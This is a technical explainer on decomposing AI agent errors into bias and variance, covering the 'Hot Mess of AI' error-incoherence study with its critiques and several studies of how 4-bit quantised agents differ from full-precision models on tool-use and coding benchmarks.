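Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the name error-incoherence for the share of total error that is variance. For a single task that either succeeds or fails, it is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

The error-incoherence of such a task equals its success rate. If one version of a model succeeds 20% of the time and another 90%, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The better version fails less often, but its failures are less consistent. (At $p = 1$ there is no error to divide, so the measure is undefined.)

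With several tasks, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. Let $m$ be the average success rate and $s^2$ the variance of the success rates across tasks. Then

$$\text{error-incoherence} = m - \frac{s^2}{1-m}$$

Agent A has $m = 0.5$ and $s^2 = 0$, so its error-incoherence is 0.5, while agent B has $s^2 = 0.25$ and an error-incoherence of 0. Error-incoherence can therefore rise because an agent succeeds more often or because its success rates on different tasks become more similar. Anyone comparing a quantised version with the original needs to see the bias and the variance separately, since the ratio alone could make a less capable version look more consistent.

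### What is allowed to vary?

Bias and variance both refer to an average over runs, so they depend on which runs count. Suppose a provider serves two quantised versions of a model and sends each request to one of them at random. The server is quiet half the time and busy half the time, and the model samples its tokens. On one task, the invented success rates are:

| | Quiet server | Busy server | Average |
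|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Version B | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A user who may get either version succeeds 70% of the time. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, divides this among the causes. With $Q$ for the quantised version and $S$ for the serving state, it reads

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid Q]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y \mid Q,S] \mid Q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid Q,S)\big]$$

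The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and a vertical bar means "with this held fixed". The terms are, in order:

- The version's part is the variance between the two averages, 90% and 50%. Each lies 0.2 from the overall average of 0.7, so this part is 0.04.
- The serving state's part is the variance between a quiet and a busy server within each version. Each rate lies 0.1 from its version's average, so this part is 0.01.
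- The sampling seed's part is what remains with the version and serving state fixed. It is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the four cells, which is 0.16.

The three parts add up to 0.21. For an agent, a changing environment would add a fourth.

Now suppose the provider assigns each user permanently to one version. For users of version A, the error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias squared and 0.09 is variance. For users of version B, the error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias squared and 0.25 is variance. Averaged over the two groups, the error is still 0.3, but bias squared has risen from 0.09 to 0.13 and variance has fallen from 0.21 to 0.17. Neither model has changed, but the 0.04 that comes from the difference between versions now counts as bias squared instead of variance.

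Data from Du and colleagues show the same effect. Qwen2.5-3B attempted 100 mathematics problems in both BF16 and FP16, and the outcome differed between the formats on 19 of them. For a user who always gets the same format, every error is bias. If a provider instead chose between the formats at random for each request, with equal probability, each of those 19 problems would have a 50% chance of failing. Another 63 fail in both formats, so the expected number of errors would be 72.5, with 67.75 from bias and 4.75 from variance.

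A researcher could also treat the quantised version as a random draw, for example by making several 4-bit copies with different calibration samples. Differences between the copies would then count as variance of the quantisation process. With only one copy, the researcher can't tell how much of its bias another 4-bit copy would share.

Fully deterministic greedy serving removes every source of variance within the model. Each task in a fixed environment then either always succeeds or always fails, so all remaining error is bias. Determinism doesn't by itself reduce the number of errors. Suppose an ordinary server solves each of 100 tasks 60% of the time, depending on its load. If the fixed order of arithmetic in a deterministic server is no better or worse than the others, that server will solve about 60 of the tasks every time and always fail the rest. The expected error is the same, but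 retrying the failed tasks without changing anything can no longer help.

### Numerical noise with and without sampling

Numerical noise can entirely determine the output at temperature zero but add almost nothing to the total variance when sampling is on. For example, two candidate tokens might have nearly tied logits, with the first ahead by 0.01 in one server state and the second ahead by 0.01 in another. Each state handles half the requests.

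| | Chance of the first token in state 1 | Chance of the first token in state 2 | Variance from the serving state | Variance from sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Temperature 1 | 50.25% | 49.75% | 0.000006 | 0.249994 | 0.25 |

When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their logits can make greedy decoding pick the other one. With sampling, the same change moves each token's probability by half a percentage point. Sampling already picks each about half the time, so the noise adds little variation.

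Sampling often changes tokens that numerical noise would not. If the leading token's logit is 2 higher than the runner-up's, rounding errors practically never change the choice, but sampling at temperature 1 picks the runner-up about 12% of the time. Turning sampling off therefore removes much of the variance in a short reply with few near-ties. In a long trajectory with hundreds of near-ties, noise alone may be enough to make every run diverge.

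The experiments by Yuan and colleagues allow a rough check. The table compares greedy and sampled results on AIME'24 in BF16, across the same six combinations of GPU count and batch size on A100 GPUs. The figures are standard deviations of accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points. The third column is an estimate for one sampled answer per question, which is the figure for 16 answers multiplied by four, assuming the answers are independent.

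| Model | One greedy answer | One sampled answer (estimate) | Average of 16 sampled answers | Average of 64 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.44 | 6.9 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.87 | 6.0 | 1.51 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.82 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.72 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

For the two reasoning models, a single greedy answer varied across set-ups nearly as much as a single sampled answer would. This is expected for long outputs, where either numerical noise or random sampling is enough to make runs diverge.

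If the serving state also shifted a model's average accuracy, averaging more answers would not remove the shift, but there is no clear sign of one. Going from 16 to 64 answers should divide the variance by four if sampling is its only source. Across the four models together, it fell by a factor of about 5.4. Precision also made little difference for the two reasoning models, whose combined variance with 64 answers was only about 12% lower in FP32 than in BF16. With six set-ups and 30 questions, these estimates are too rough to rule out a shift of a few tenths of a point.

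Yuan and colleagues suggest that sampling in BF16 may require substantially more runs than sampling at higher precision. Their data support this only in a limited sense. If every run has its own independent seed and serving state, the variance on a question is $p(1-p)$ whatever its source, so noise can't increase it without changing $p$. Higher precision helps more when researchers reuse the same seeds in every set-up. If all the runs share one serving state that shifts the average, more runs in that state won't remove the shift.

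Two results from the previous section also fit the contrast between long and short outputs. Sampling didn't increase the spread of agents' scores in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, but it more than doubled the instability of single replies in *The Instability of Safety*. No published experiment seems to have measured all three parts of the variance on the same agent tasks.

### The "hot mess" experiments

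In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence for a different purpose, to ask whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose failures follow no pattern. They treat consistent failures as bias and inconsistent ones as variance.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. Unless they stated otherwise, they collected at least 30 samples per question. The tasks came from GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench Verified and a set of safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten random sets of example questions in the prompt, one set at a time, and ran each with three sampling seeds.

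The study varied the sampling seeds and the example prompts, but not the precision or the serving state. It used the commercial models through the companies' own services, where server load could also have changed between samples. Any numerical noise is therefore mixed with the effects of sampling in the study's variance, and the study does not show how large that noise was.

For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the decomposition based on KL divergence. Let $f$ be the probabilities that a model gives to the options in one sample, and let $y$ be 1 for the correct option $c^*$ and 0 for the others. Then

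$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f(c^*)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the average error, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct option. The first term on the right plays the role of bias squared and the second is the variance. The average prediction $\bar f$ is a geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1:

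$$\bar f(c) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\ln f(c)]\big)$$

Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 80% in one sample and 20% in another. The average prediction is 50%. The bias term is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, and the variance term is 0.223. They add up to 0.916, which is also the average of −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.2. Error-incoherence is the variance term divided by this total, or about 24%. A decomposition based on squared errors gives 26% for the same predictions.

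The logarithm becomes infinite if a model gives the correct option a probability of zero, so Hägele and colleagues add $10^{-12}$ to every probability. A single zero still counts as an error of about 27.6, so a few overconfident answers could dominate the result. The researchers report the same general pattern with squared errors, which don't have this problem.

With more than two options, a model that never answers correctly can still have variance. The squared-error version of error-incoherence is zero if the model always picks the same wrong option, and one third if it picks each of three wrong options equally often.

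On SWE-bench, they applied the squared-error formula to each unit test in a task and averaged the results. A run that reached 250 messages or one hour counted as having changed no tests, so a slow server could also have affected an outcome.

### Longer reasoning, larger models

For all the models and tasks in the study, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions on SWE-bench. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, because models reason longer about harder questions. The rise therefore isn't explained by higher accuracy, which can also increase error-incoherence, as described above.

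Hägele and colleagues also split the samples for each GPQA question at the median length, and the runs for each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although average accuracy was similar in both halves. In the formula for several tasks, if $m$ stays the same, error-incoherence can rise only if the tasks' success rates become less extreme, with fewer tasks that always succeed or always fail.

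Allowing models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger reasoning budget helps models to backtrack and correct mistakes. But when they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning, they found no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use of "Wait" was associated with higher error-incoherence.

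Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest group it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. It also rose on the hardest group for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models. Hägele and colleagues assume the answer key has no mistakes, but mistakes could explain part of the fall on easy questions. When the key is wrong, a strong model would consistently give the right answer and be marked wrong, which counts as bias.

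In a separate experiment, small networks with 47,000 to 5 million weights were trained to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so their error-incoherence rose with size. Decoding was greedy, and the variance came from different starting points. This is a different kind of variance from that in the language-model experiments, which came from different samples for the same question.

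### Objections and replies

The study drew criticism within days on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. Under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" even though it would hardly ever fail, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly "coherent".

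In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the study's authors agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on its conference page still uses "incoherence". Another author replied that a model whose few errors are mostly variance would still be safer than one whose errors are consistent, because it would be less likely to pursue an unwanted goal across many runs.

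RobertM also accuses the study of emphasising the results in which larger models were more incoherent. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. The author who defended the study replied that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise. But one of those two is the experiment with small networks, and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. Neither measures the errors of a deployed language model. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the evidence.

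The result on reasoning length is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the options, while a longer chain could justify more. Longer answers to a question would then vary more because of the question, whichever model wrote them. A model that is undecided between two options may also write more before it settles on one, so indecision could cause both the length and the variation. Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question can't distinguish between these explanations.

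The definition of error-incoherence does not guarantee that it is higher for harder tasks. If a task is so hard that the agent fails it every time, the agent's error is pure bias. This case contradicts one commenter's argument that the result is trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance.

Another commenter objected that a player who randomises for good strategic reasons, as in poker, would count as incoherent. The objection holds only if the target is one particular move. If the target is a result, different ways of reaching it add no error. For example, two agents that fix the same bug with different code both have zero error if all the tests pass.

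*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The measure also doesn't separate the causes discussed in this section. A high value shows that outcomes differ between runs, but not whether the difference comes from sampling, the example prompts, the serving state or the environment.

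### Averaging as a remedy for variance

Hägele and colleagues also tested ensembling, which means combining several answers to the same question. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32. The expected error of an average of $E$ independent answers is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

The measurements matched the formula. Variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ while bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence fell as well.

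Averaging reduces only the variance from whatever changes between the answers. In the example with two quantised versions, runs of version B with different seeds and server loads would average 50%, however many there were. Including version A would raise the average to 70%, but a user would do better to run version A alone. On a deterministic greedy server, every answer would be identical, so averaging would achieve nothing unless the operator switched sampling on and varied the seed, or varied the prompt.

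Many tasks need a single answer instead of an average probability. The usual solution is a majority vote, but this can lower accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote among three independent answers is right 64.8% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time, and its accuracy approaches zero as the number of votes grows. Voting makes the result more consistent by moving it towards the model's most common answer, so it turns variance into bias when that answer is wrong.

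Agents' results are harder to combine, because edited file systems can't be averaged. Hägele and colleagues note that ensembling is impractical when an agent's actions in the world can't be undone. An agent can still draft several plans before it acts and follow the majority. In the log-cleaning example, the agent sets out to delete the files in 10% of runs. With a majority vote over five plans drafted under independent server loads, that would fall below 1%. But if a quantised version favoured deletion 90% of the time, the same vote would raise its deletion rate above 99%.

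## Does a quantised agent behave differently from the original?

A 4-bit agent usually completes about as many tasks as the original, but not always the same ones, and it can make many more mistakes along the way. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues found that compressed language models can likewise give about as many correct single answers as the originals, but not always to the same questions. They counted the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy can stay about the same despite these changes because the gains and losses cancel.

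Reporting both turnover and net gain shows flips that would cancel out in the net gain alone. Turnover is the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction. Net gain is the share that change from failure to success minus the share that change from success to failure. For example, Du and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-3B from BF16 to FP16. Of 100 problems, the model solved 10 it had previously failed and failed 9 it had previously solved, so turnover was 19% and net gain was 1 percentage point.

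High turnover alone doesn't show that a model has changed. Suppose the original solves a task with probability $p$ and the quantised version with probability $q$, in independent runs. Switching from the quantised version to the original rescues a share $p(1-q)$ of runs and spoils a share $q(1-p)$, so

$$\text{turnover} = p + q - 2pq, \qquad \text{net gain} = p - q$$

If both probabilities are 50%, half of all outcomes flip and the net gain is zero. Two runs of the same agent would give the same figures.

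*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) extends the count of flips to coding and tool use. According to Felicio's summary, it found that KL divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities shift, tracks how much two versions disagree but not which of them is right.

### The same score with twice as many errors

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the behaviour behind quantised agents' scores on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. In its telecom tasks, the agent has tools for the company's records, but it has to ask the customer to use the tools that check and change settings on the customer's phone.

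The clearest result comes from Gemma-4-31B, an open model that attempted 114 telecom tasks four times each. The BF16 original solved 66.7% of these episodes and the 4-bit version 65.4%, a gap smaller than the roughly 1.5 points by which the score varied between repeats of the same test. But the share of the agent's calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% in the original to 38.3% in the 4-bit version.

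The 4-bit agent made 1,646 of these wrong tool calls, compared with the original's 649. All but 3 named a tool that the original had also wrongly called, and nearly all named real tools on the customer's phone. The 4-bit agent was confusing its own role with the customer's more often rather than inventing tools.

In one pair of episodes, a customer abroad couldn't send picture messages. Both versions found that the phone was using a slow network and got the customer to change the setting. The BF16 agent then asked the customer to check whether messages could be sent, and solved the task. The 4-bit agent had tried to run that check itself four times and later made six calls to another of the phone's tools. The tenth error ended the episode. Jang and colleagues blame the tool calls for the failure, but the BF16 agent had also enabled roaming for the customer's line, a step that doesn't appear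 in the abridged transcript of the 4-bit episode.

Jang and colleagues tested six models on telecom tasks and four of them also on retail tasks. The error rate rose significantly in only two of these ten pairs of model and task type. One of the two was Qwen-3.5-27B on telecom, where it rose from 0.26% to 1.21%. No pair showed a significant change in score. At 8 bits, no pair showed a significant rise in errors, and the 8-bit Gemma-4-31B called unavailable tools slightly less often than the original did.

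Jang and colleagues suggest measuring a model's error rate before quantising it, since quantisation has little to amplify if the model almost never makes a mistake. However, a high rate doesn't predict a large increase. A smaller Gemma model made the same kind of error in 19.3% of its calls at full precision, about as often as Gemma-4-31B, but its rate rose only to 23.1% at 4 bits, which wasn't a statistically significant increase.

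### What the ten-error allowance hid

In τ²-bench, Gemma-4-31B averaged 1.45 failed tool calls per episode in BF16 and 3.64 at 4 bits. A call to an unavailable tool only returns an error message, so an agent can still finish the task if it corrects itself before the tenth failed call, which ends the episode. Both versions recovered 55% of the time after at least one failed call. The 4-bit agent made 29% more tool calls per episode, which offsets some of the saving from quantisation.

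Jang and colleagues rescored their logged episodes, counting one as solved only if it contained no more than a given number of failed calls. The gap between the two versions was 1.3 points with a limit of ten, 7.5 with a limit of five and 16.7 with a limit of two. In the other nine pairs, tightening the limit from ten to two never widened the gap by more than 0.2 points.

These figures are projections, because the researchers didn't rerun the agents under a lower limit. An agent that knew about a strict limit might also behave more cautiously. Only one of the pairs compared had many added errors, so the comparison is weak evidence for the explanation.

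The allowance also explains only part of why the score barely changed. At 4 bits, 46 episodes reached the limit of ten and failed, compared with 5 in BF16. The extra 41 are 9% of all episodes, but the score fell by only 1.3 points, so the agent would probably have failed many of those tasks anyway.

The allowance could be much smaller for an agent with other tools. Calling a phone tool that the agent can't reach is harmless, but deleting the wrong log files does damage, and the agent may not get a second attempt.

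### Does a repair prompt help?

Jang and colleagues then added a repair loop to five of the telecom models, in which software checks every tool call before running it. If the tool doesn't exist or the arguments have the wrong form, the software returns an error message and prompts the model for a corrected call, up to three times. The table gives the results for Gemma-4-31B.

| | BF16 | 4-bit | BF16 with repair | 4-bit with repair |
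|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes solved | 66.7% | 65.4% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Calls naming an unavailable tool | 19.5% | 38.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per episode | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Episodes that reached the error limit, out of 456 | 5 | 46 | 0 | 0 |

The 4-bit agent's score rose by 5.9 points, which put it above the original's score without repair. This was the only significant gain among the 15 combinations of model and precision. Some other scores fell slightly, but not significantly.

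Part of the fall in errors comes from how they are counted. The loop catches a bad call before it reaches the benchmark, so the call no longer counts as a failure or uses up the allowance. In one published episode, the software intervened at four turns, but the log recorded no tool errors.

The test also does not show that repair specifically undoes the effect of quantisation. The BF16 agent gained 2.2 points too. The two gains differed by 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 10.7, so the repair loop may help both versions equally.

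An error message that asks the agent to correct its call gives it information that a plain retry does not. In one episode without this repair step, the 4-bit agent called the same unavailable tool ten times in a row. Jang and colleagues also suggest constrained decoding, in which the serving software allows only names from the agent's tool list. This would rule out calls to unavailable tools, though the agent could still choose the wrong tool.

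### Coding agents that take a different route

An agent can also change its method without making more errors. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave agents 115 competition programming problems and let them run and revise their code before answering. They compared BF16 with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions of four models, using three sampling seeds. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, changed its approach the most:

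| Version | Solved without running code | Solved after running code | Total out of 345 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| AWQ | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| GPTQ | 3 | 20 | 23 |

Sampling can't easily explain such a shift. The AWQ agent also solved eight problems that the BF16 agent had solved without running any code, and it ran its code before answering every time. The change isn't necessarily harmful. The agents had instructions to always test their code before giving a final answer, so the 4-bit versions followed their instructions more closely, though they took more steps.

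Devstral-Small, a model built for agents, moved in the opposite direction. It tried to run its code in 42.0% of attempts in BF16, 27.0% with AWQ and 21.4% with GPTQ. The quantised versions also wrote fewer programs that crashed and more that gave wrong answers or ran out of time. These are all differences in method or execution, and nothing suggests that either model understood the problems differently.

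Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of their eight comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. This is weak evidence that there was no loss. In each of the six comparisons with Qwen models, the attempts that only the BF16 version solved outnumbered those that only the quantised version solved, by 68 to 29 in total. The six aren't independent, since AWQ and GPTQ share the same BF16 runs. The largest Qwen model solved 48 attempts in BF16 and only 37 with AWQ, a drop of nearly a quarter. The quantised versions of Devstral did slightly better than the original.

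### Four continuations from one decision

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, restarted agents from a saved point, because comparing whole episodes can't show which decision changed the outcome. They ran 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench and found the first decision at which the quantised model and the BF16 model would act differently, ignoring differences in wording alone. From that point, with the same conversation and database, they ran the task to its end in four ways, covering every combination of which model chose the current action and which made all the later decisions.

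In one airline task, the quantised model wanted to look up a reservation number that didn't exist, while the BF16 model wanted to look up the customer's profile. Only one of the four combinations succeeded:

| | Quantised model continues | BF16 model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised model's action | fails | fails |
| BF16 model's action | fails | succeeds |

A test that replaced only the action would have concluded that more precision made no difference here.

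Lyu and colleagues also kept numerical noise out of the comparison. They rounded the weights to 4-bit values but ran both models with the same BF16 arithmetic and batch-invariant kernels. When they restarted from 924 saved points without changing anything, every outcome matched the original run. Their results therefore don't cover the 4-bit kernels that a provider would use.

One study tested four quantised versions on 85 retail and airline tasks, with 20 variants of each prompt that differed only in a session identifier. Replacing a single action with the BF16 model's choice changed the outcome of 18.6% of runs, with 9.6% going from failure to success and 9.0% from success to failure. The net gain was only 0.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to 3.4). Letting the BF16 model take over, with or without its own first action, also had an average effect close to zero.

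On 34 further telecom tasks, which the researchers had set aside in advance, replacing one action rescued 5.2% of runs and spoiled 9.8%, a net loss of 4.6 points (90% interval 2.0 to 7.2). The quantised model may have struggled to follow up an action that it wouldn't have chosen, but the experiment didn't test this. The loss may also be particular to these tasks. On a different set of 80 telecom tasks, two of the same three quantised versions had net changes of +2.7 and −0.6 points, both with wide intervals.

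The benefit was small partly because the BF16 model wasn't clearly the better agent. At the 4-billion-weight size, it solved 35.8% of the tasks when it ran them from start to finish, while the GPTQ version solved 40.0%. On average, the four quantised versions solved 1.5 percentage points more tasks than the BF16 model, but the interval for that difference included zero.

### Do changed outcomes mean that more bits were needed?

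BF16 turned failure into success in 9.6% of runs, which on its own might suggest that those runs had failed for lack of precision. Lyu and colleagues tested this explanation with two changes that kept the number of bits the same.

The first test replaced the BF16 model with a second 4-bit GPTQ version of each model, made from a different sample of the same calibration data. This second version chose one action at the first point where it disagreed with the original 4-bit version. That changed 17.7% of outcomes, compared with 16.8% when the BF16 model chose the action in the matching test. The difference was not significant. But when the substitute also made all the later decisions, the BF16 model changed more outcomes, 193 of 1,020 compared with 149 for the second 4-bit version.

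For the second change, Lyu and colleagues reversed the order of the arguments in the quantised model's own tool calls. This didn't affect what the tool did, because a call lists its arguments by name, and software treats a call with `city` before `days` the same as one with `days` before `city`. It did slightly change the text that the model read afterwards. Of 300 runs, 10 went from failure to success and 10 from success to failure, a turnover of 6.7%. Using the BF16 model's action on the same runs gave a turnover of 9.0%, and again the difference was not significant.

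Changing any of these things can alter the agent's later actions, and some of the altered runs happen to succeed. If a failing 4-bit run succeeds when the BF16 model chooses the action at one step, the outcome depended on that choice. To attribute the success to the extra precision, we would also need to show that the BF16 action does better than a different 4-bit action at the same step.

Lyu and colleagues compared the BF16 model's action with the second 4-bit version's at 510 places in Qwen3-8B's runs. When the quantised model continued the run, the BF16 action was 1.0 point better (interval −4.2 to 6.2). When the BF16 model continued it, the BF16 action was 0.8 points better (interval −2.2 to 3.8). These results don't establish a benefit, but they don't rule out one of a few points.

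The same caution applies when comparing companies that host the same open model. If an agent fails with one provider and succeeds with another, the first may be using fewer bits, a different 4-bit copy, or software that formats and reads tool calls differently. Even a reliable difference between the two providers' success rates wouldn't show which of these was responsible.

### Where quantisation clearly lowers success

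With weights below 4 bits or a heavily compressed cache, more precision can make a clear difference. Lyu and colleagues tried five such settings. The table gives the net gain, in percentage points, from three ways of using the BF16 model, counting only runs in which the two models disagreed at some point.

| Quantised version | BF16 chooses one action | BF16 takes over from the next step | Both |
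|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | −1.3 | +4.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit KV cache | +5.2 | +9.4 | +12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | +2.1 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4-bit KV cache | +3.3 | −0.8 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 3-bit weights (round-to-nearest) | −0.4 | +15.3 | +18.4 |

In the last column, only the gains of 12.4 and 18.4 points have intervals that exclude zero. These were exploratory tests with three prompt variants each, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. But the two 3-bit versions of Qwen3-8B differ only in how the weights were rounded, which suggests that the rounding method can matter as much as the number of bits. With round-to-nearest, one good action did not help, because the quantised model then had to continue by itself.

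The 4-bit caches in the table use a rotation, which transforms the cached values before rounding. Without it, a 4-bit cache performed very badly. On a separate test of tool calling, both Qwen3 models with such a cache failed all of the nearly 800 items on which they disagreed with the BF16 model.

In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three models built for Polish at precisions down to 2-bit weights. The models had to answer requests in Polish using weather tools described in English. They ran at temperature zero, and the tools always returned the same output for the same input. The table gives the share of 67 tasks that each model completed. There was no 16-bit version, so 8 bits is the baseline.

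| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 83.6% | 74.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 46.3% | 52.2% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. At 3 bits and above, the results don't fall steadily as precision decreases. Bielik-11B's dip at 4 bits was not significant after Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the collapse appeared between 4 and 3 bits because the scoring rejected answers in which a model had rounded an intermediate result.

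The two Bielik models failed in very different ways at 2 bits, although the smaller one derives from the larger one's base model. Failed runs of the smaller model, which has 7 billion weights, typically lasted four steps. In 37 of its 64 failures, the larger model answered immediately without calling any tool. All but one of those answers reported the weather or said an alert had been sent, with no evidence. Eighteen of them followed the pattern of an example sentence about Kraków in the model's instructions.

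Here too, repair helped only with certain errors. At 8 bits, Bielik-Minitron-7B often put a tool's name in the wrong field of its call, and allowing one automatic repair attempt per faulty step raised its score from 44.8% to 56.7%. The larger model didn't make that mistake, and repair didn't change its score at 8 bits.

Small differences between precisions mean little in tests of this size. Prejzner reran Bielik-11B at a temperature of 0.7 with three seeds, and the seed affected the score far more than the choice between 8 and 3 bits. The 8-bit model completed 8, 49 and 48 of the 67 tasks, and the 3-bit model completed 13, 43 and 51.

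### Falling back to full precision

A provider could use the quantised model for most decisions and call the original for difficult ones. Lyu and colleagues describe an existing system that uses the KL divergence between the two models to learn when to call the original. But a large divergence shows only that calling the original could change the outcome, not whether it would improve it.

Lyu and colleagues tested a simpler rule that doesn't need to run the BF16 model first. It calls the BF16 model if any token in the quantised model's action has a small margin. They applied the rule to 1,020 decisions. Using the BF16 action would have turned 38 failed runs into successes and 31 successful runs into failures.

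At its broadest setting, the rule selected 222 decisions, including 27 of the 69 that changed an outcome. A random selection of the same size would have included about 14, so small margins helped to find the decisions that mattered. But the 27 consisted of 16 rescues and 11 spoiled runs, a net gain of 5, which was not significantly better than the gain of about 2 expected from random selection. The strictest setting did a little better, with 6 rescues and 2 spoiled runs from 50 decisions, but this wasn't significant either after correction for testing three settings.

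A perfect rule, choosing all 38 rescues and none of the harmful changes, would have raised the success rate by only 3.7 points. The system also has to keep the BF16 model available, which loses much of the memory that quantisation saved if both models run on the same machine.

The form of the fallback also matters. At 27% of the points where the 4-bit and BF16 models disagreed, the effect of the BF16 action depended on which model continued afterwards. A developer who plans to hand the rest of the task to the BF16 model therefore can't rely on a test that replaced only one action. Lyu and colleagues recommend testing the exact fallback that will be deployed, and subtracting the tasks it causes to fail from the tasks it rescues. Their results give little reason to use a fallback for a 4-bit version that performs as well as the original on average. For a badly damaged version, handing over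 the whole task works better than replacing one action, but a better quantised version may make the fallback unnecessary.

### When errors grow and when outcomes flip both ways

Jang and colleagues found that errors increased, while Lyu and colleagues found that some outcomes improved and others got worse. Both can be true because error rates and task outcomes are different measures. In Jang and colleagues' test of Gemma-4-31B, the 4-bit version had twice the original's error rate, but it did better than the original on 26 tasks, worse on 33 and equally well on 55.

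Jang and colleagues explain the growth in errors by small margins. If a model sometimes calls the wrong tool, the right and wrong names probably have similar logits, so a slight shift can change the choice. But a shift that is equally likely to go either way also corrects some mistakes. It increases errors overall only if the right tool was narrowly ahead more often than it was narrowly behind. Let $e$ be the original error rate and suppose that quantisation reverses a share $f$ of right and wrong choices alike. The new error rate is

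$$e' = e(1-f) + (1-e)f = e + f(1-2e)$$

If 20 of every 100 choices are wrong and 30% of both right and wrong choices are reversed, 6 mistakes become correct and 24 correct choices become mistakes. The error rate rises to 38%, close to what Jang and colleagues measured. The match is weak evidence, because this calculation treats every call as equally close to a tie. It's also possible that this 4-bit version is consistently biased towards the phone's tools. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the logs contain no token probabilities and the researchers tested only one 4-bit version.

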